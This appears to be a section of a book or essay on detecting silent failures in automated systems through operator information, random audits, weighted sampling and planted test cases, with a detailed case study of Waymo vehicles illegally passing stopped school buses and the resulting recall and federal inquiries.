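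### Telling operators what the system cannot announce

The simplest remedy is to tell operators that a problem can exist even when the system gives no alert, but how much this helps depends on what they are told. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 people different figures about an automatic threat detector. Some learned how often it was right overall, and others how often its alerts and its silences were right. A third group learned what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless scenes it correctly passed. The third group used the detector less appropriately and scored lower, probably because its figures are of little use without the base rate of threats.

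Even the right kind of figure can discourage an operator from watching. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, both for bags with a threat and for bags without, where 1% of bags contain a threat. When the scanner raises no alarm, it is right 99.95% of the time. An officer who hears that number seems to have little reason to look.

An operator can do more with information about *where* silent failures occur. Suppose a delivery robot fails silently in 0.05% of cases, each silent failure costs 1,000, and a glance at the picture costs 1 and always reveals the problem. A glance at a random case saves 0.5 on average, so it isn't worth making. Now suppose half of the silent failures happen at building sites, which make up 1% of cases. The chance of a silent failure at a site is 0.025% / 1% = 2.5%, so a glance there saves 25 on average.

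There is little direct evidence that such information works. In the closest test, which Du and colleagues cite, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how often an automatic monitor would catch abnormal readings, either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Participants had to step in when the monitor failed to correct a reading. They showed no clear benefit over participants in an earlier study who had no such information. However, they were given only an overall rate, which did not show them where to look.

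The results from Dixon's students are more encouraging. They knew beforehand that their aid would miss failures and which gauge to watch, and they caught 95% of the misses. The aid missed failures in 32 of 80 trials, so experience kept confirming the warning. Drivers who rarely encountered failures did much worse despite good information, both in Victor's test-track study and at the junction in Hopkins's simulator.

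The information therefore seems most likely to help if the operator receives it when it applies and is told what to do. For example, when a delivery robot makes its required stop at a building site, its camera picture could show "Overhead loads not checked: look up before you continue". For failures that nobody has found yet, the designer can say only that the system may fail without warning, which leaves the operator with the 0.05% and no better idea of where to look.

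## Checking the arrangement in use

Once a system is in service, its log records every handover request, with the time, the question and the operator's answer. But a silent failure leaves the same entry as a correct decision, so nobody can count silent failures by searching the log.

Complaints and accidents reveal some unknown unknowns, but only if someone notices and reports what happened. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and no bus driver had reported it to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD). According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found out by reviewing video from its bus cameras, which it did only because a similar incident in Atlanta had made the news.

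### Auditing decisions the system did not flag

A firm can look for silent failures by auditing a random sample of the decisions its system made without consulting an operator. The sample has to be random because picking the least confident decisions would miss errors made with high confidence. A person then decides each case from the raw evidence before seeing the system's answer, since people who see a wrong answer first tend to be swayed by it. If the two answers differ, a second person decides which is right.

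If a share *p* of these decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that 3,000 checks find no errors is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clean audit puts a limit on the error rate, as a clean endurance run does before release. If *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 checks.

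An audit that does find errors leaves more room for doubt than the raw count suggests.

| Errors found in 3,000 checks | Best estimate of the error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

These figures assume that the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who catches only 80% of errors needs 3,750 checks instead of 3,000. The auditor also needs evidence unaffected by the system's own blind spots. Someone who audits the sales agent's report by reading its summary will not discover that the file labelled "March" contains the figures for May. The buses' own cameras in Austin were useful because they filmed every passing car, whether or not the car had recognised the bus.

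At 30 seconds a check, 3,000 checks take 25 hours, which most firms could manage every month. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the same level of assurance requires 300,000 checks, which take 2,500 hours, so random audits are a poor defence against very rare disasters.

### Weighting the sample towards serious errors

The upper limit applies only to the conditions in the sample. An audit of delivery robots in June gives no information about how they handle snow, and an audit of last month's software may give little about this month's. Some conditions in the sample may also appear only rarely.

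Suppose the robots make 100,000 decisions a month without asking, 5,000 of them at road crossings and 95,000 on pavements. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 crossings. If none of those is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at crossings is 2%, or 100 wrong crossings a month. That limit is too high if a wrong crossing can kill someone.

The firm can put more of its checks where errors do the most harm. A standard rule from survey statistics, adapted to include harm, makes the number of checks in each group proportional to

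*N* × *C* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of decisions in the group, *C* the harm from an error and *p* the firm's best guess at the error rate. If the firm guesses the same rate for both groups and thinks an error at a crossing is 100 times as harmful, the ratio of crossings to pavements is 500,000 to 95,000. About 2,500 of the 3,000 checks then go to crossings, and a clean result there would bring the upper limit down from 2% to 0.12%.

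The raw result of a weighted audit is misleading, so the firm has to undo the weighting before it quotes an overall rate. Say the audit finds 5 errors in 2,500 checks at crossings (0.2%) and 2 in 500 on pavements (0.4%). The raw share is 7 in 3,000, or 0.23%. But pavements account for 95% of the decisions, so the estimate for the whole system is

0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.39%

The firm can only weight its checks toward dangers that people have already thought of. It should also spread some checks at random over the rest of the work, because a blind spot that nobody has imagined could be in the most routine part.

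### Five measures to keep

The audit gives the rate of silent errors, which can't be found from the log. With that rate, a firm can track five measures that together cover the doubt signal, the threshold, the request, the operator and the division of work.

| Measure | How to get it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors flagged | Requests where the system's own guess was wrong, divided by those plus the silent errors estimated from the audit | How well the system detects its own limits |
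| Share of requests needed | Requests where the system's own guess was wrong, divided by all requests | How much of the operator's time false alarms take up |
| Slowest response times | The time within which 99% of requests get an answer, with unanswered ones included | Whether the time budget and the fallback are adequate |
| Operator's accuracy on handed-back cases | A second, independent decision on a sample of requests | The error rate *h* in the cost rule |
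| Error rate at each level of automation | Errors divided by decisions, separately for the system alone, the system with someone watching, and the operator with and without its advice | Whether the work is divided sensibly |

The first two measures require the system to record its own best guess before it asks, even if the operator never sees it. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the request was needed. The two measures also have to be read together, because a system that asks for help once a year, and needs it that time, scores 100% on requests needed even though it may be missing nearly every error.

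Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases and makes 1,000 requests, of which 400 were needed. An audit of 3,000 of the other 99,000 cases finds 3 errors, which implies about 99 in all. The system has then flagged 400 of about 499 errors, or 80%. This estimate is imprecise because the audit found only three errors. The 95% range for the number of unflagged errors is about 20 to 290, so the share flagged could be between 58% and 95%. A manager would have no reason to act if the figure moved from 80% to 75% the following month.

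Average response times leave out the requests that operators never answer, which are the ones that matter most. If operators answer 980 of 1,000 requests in ten seconds each and never answer the other 20, the average is still ten seconds. The fallback has to handle those 20, and they are few enough for someone to read every one and see whether the operator was away, overloaded or confused by the question.

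Error rates at different levels of automation are easy to misread because the levels get different cases. If the system is wrong in 0.1% of the cases it decides alone and the operator is wrong in 5% of the cases handed over, the operator may still be the better judge, because the operator gets all the difficult cases. The same problem arises with cars if the automation drives on motorways and people take over in towns. For a fair comparison, the firm can give the operator a small random share of the cases the system would normally decide alone and compare both sets of answers. This is safe for scans and invoices, but needless handovers in traffic create risks.

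### Planted test cases

An audit measures how often the system fails silently. It can't easily measure how often a supervising operator would catch those failures, because a good system produces too few of them to estimate a rate. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who may work for years without seeing a bomb, and address it by planting test cases.

In *threat image projection*, software merges an X-ray of a gun, knife or explosive device into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it and presses a button, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener clears the bag, it displays a message that a threat was missed. The software records each result, so the airport learns how detection varies between people, kinds of threat and times of day. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used such records from one airport and found that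 detection fell with time on duty when bags were coming through quickly.

The planted images may also improve detection, because people tend to miss what they seldom see. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching pictures for targets missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on every answer. This helped them keep finding targets in the periods that followed, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

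But the later experiments also showed that when targets were rare, people were less willing to say "yes", though no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. If planted images work by restoring that willingness, they should also cause more false alarms and needless bag searches. It is very hard to measure whether they help screeners find real bombs, because there are so few. There is better evidence that planted images measure screeners' performance than that they cure inattention.

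Operators can also mistake a test for a real threat. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport reported what looked like a bomb in a bag. It was a planted image, but the software failed to display the message that identified it as a test. The alarm disrupted the airport for about two hours.

Planted cases can test how well operators respond to a handover request and whether they notice a problem without one. For the first test, the delivery firm could send its remote operators a recorded request with a known answer, such as one showing a pavement with a crane overhead. For the second, it could play a recording of a crane without a request. Only the second test shows how well operators would catch a silent failure. In both tests, the software must make sure that no robot acts on the operator's answer and that real requests aren't delayed. Making a moving car steer wrongly to test its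 driver would be dangerous on a public road, so tests of drivers need a simulator or a closed track.

Scoring an individual operator takes many tests. Someone who catches 18 of 20 planted cases scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from 68% to 99%. Frequent tests also change the behavior they measure, because an operator who meets a planted crane every day will look for cranes. A firm that relies on the resulting score in its safety case has to keep testing at the same rate, because the score only describes operators who are tested that often.

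### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's record with school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. The incident that drew attention took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near pupils who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

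The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report and opened an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Austin's cameras soon confirmed this. Austin ISD's first 19 videos cover the period from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the district put the average at 1.5 violations a week.

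Waymo explained the fault, an unknown unknown for the cars, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. New software, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

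Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

### Did the repair work?

The district complained that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo reassured it in a letter of 5 November. These five are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because they took place by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing it, and the cars involved may not have had it yet.

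Later incidents are harder to explain away. The district's total had reached 24 incidents by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Audacy reports another incident on 25 March 2026, which federal investigators added to an open inquiry.

Five violations in the two months to mid-January may still be an improvement. Allowing for holidays, that period had roughly six school weeks, and the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine violations. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer. The Austin figures from that winter therefore show that violations continued, but not whether they had become rarer.

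The recall may also have dealt with only part of the problem. At least seven of the first 19 violations in Austin were not among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Waymo's explanation concerns cars that stop or are stopping and then set off again, but the engineer Phil Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. The incident on 12 January differed from both kinds, because a remote assistant wrongly told a stationary car that the bus had no active signals.

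| What happened | Did the car ask for help? | What a repair has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes without visibly stopping | No request reported | How the car recognises the bus and its signals, or how it responds to them |
| The car stops, decides it is in the way and drives on | Not in Waymo's description | The rule about priority vehicles, which the recall changed |
| The car stops, asks, and gets a wrong answer | Yes | The question, the assistant's view and training, and the check on the answer |

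The update could have worked perfectly on the second row and left the other two unchanged. A single count of "school bus incidents" combines all three rows, so it can't show which repair is still needed.

Keeping Waymo's cars off the roads while school buses were running would have reduced all three at once. The district asked the company to do this for four hours each morning and four each evening, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. Koopman argues that Waymo should have taken stopped school buses out of its operating domain until it had shown that its repair worked, for example by avoiding scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times. This seems the better course after a first repair has failed to end the incidents, because an exclusion works even when nobody knows the cause, and the company can lift it once there is evidence that the problem is fixed.

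Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo updated the software, it said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough figures suggest the opposite. He compares 24 violations among Waymo's 200 or so cars in Austin, or 12%, with about 1% of the city's human drivers. But his comparison is per vehicle, and a robotaxi that works all day may meet ten times as many school buses as a commuter's car. If so, the gap disappears. Neither Waymo nor Koopman gives the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which would settle the question.

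### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query will assess the update and look for the causes of the later incidents.

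Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this reply and points out that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. It also notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Most of the known incidents came after the update, but this is weaker evidence that it failed than it seems. The period after the update is several times as long as the part of the school year before it, so there could have been more incidents in total but fewer per week. Schools and reporters were also watching for Waymo cars by then, so they may have noticed more of the incidents. Some of the later ones may have been caused by wrong answers from remote assistants, which this update could not have prevented. Still, a majority of the known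 incidents is a large share to occur after an update that Waymo had presented as the remedy.

The arithmetic for a clean audit also applies to the company's reply. April to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks. If Austin's cameras were running throughout and recorded no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would be good evidence that something Waymo did after the winter worked in Austin.

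The conclusion does not carry over to cities without such cameras. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to film a violation. The two counts for that city already differ, with six violations in the Claims Journal report and nine in Education Week (2026). A lack of citations there could mean that the cars now stop or that nobody was filming.

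Waymo could get a better answer from its own recordings by auditing a random sample of encounters with stopped school buses in every city. It would have to choose the encounters using bus timetables or the districts' tracking data, because searching for moments when its cars recognised a school bus would leave out every bus they failed to recognise.
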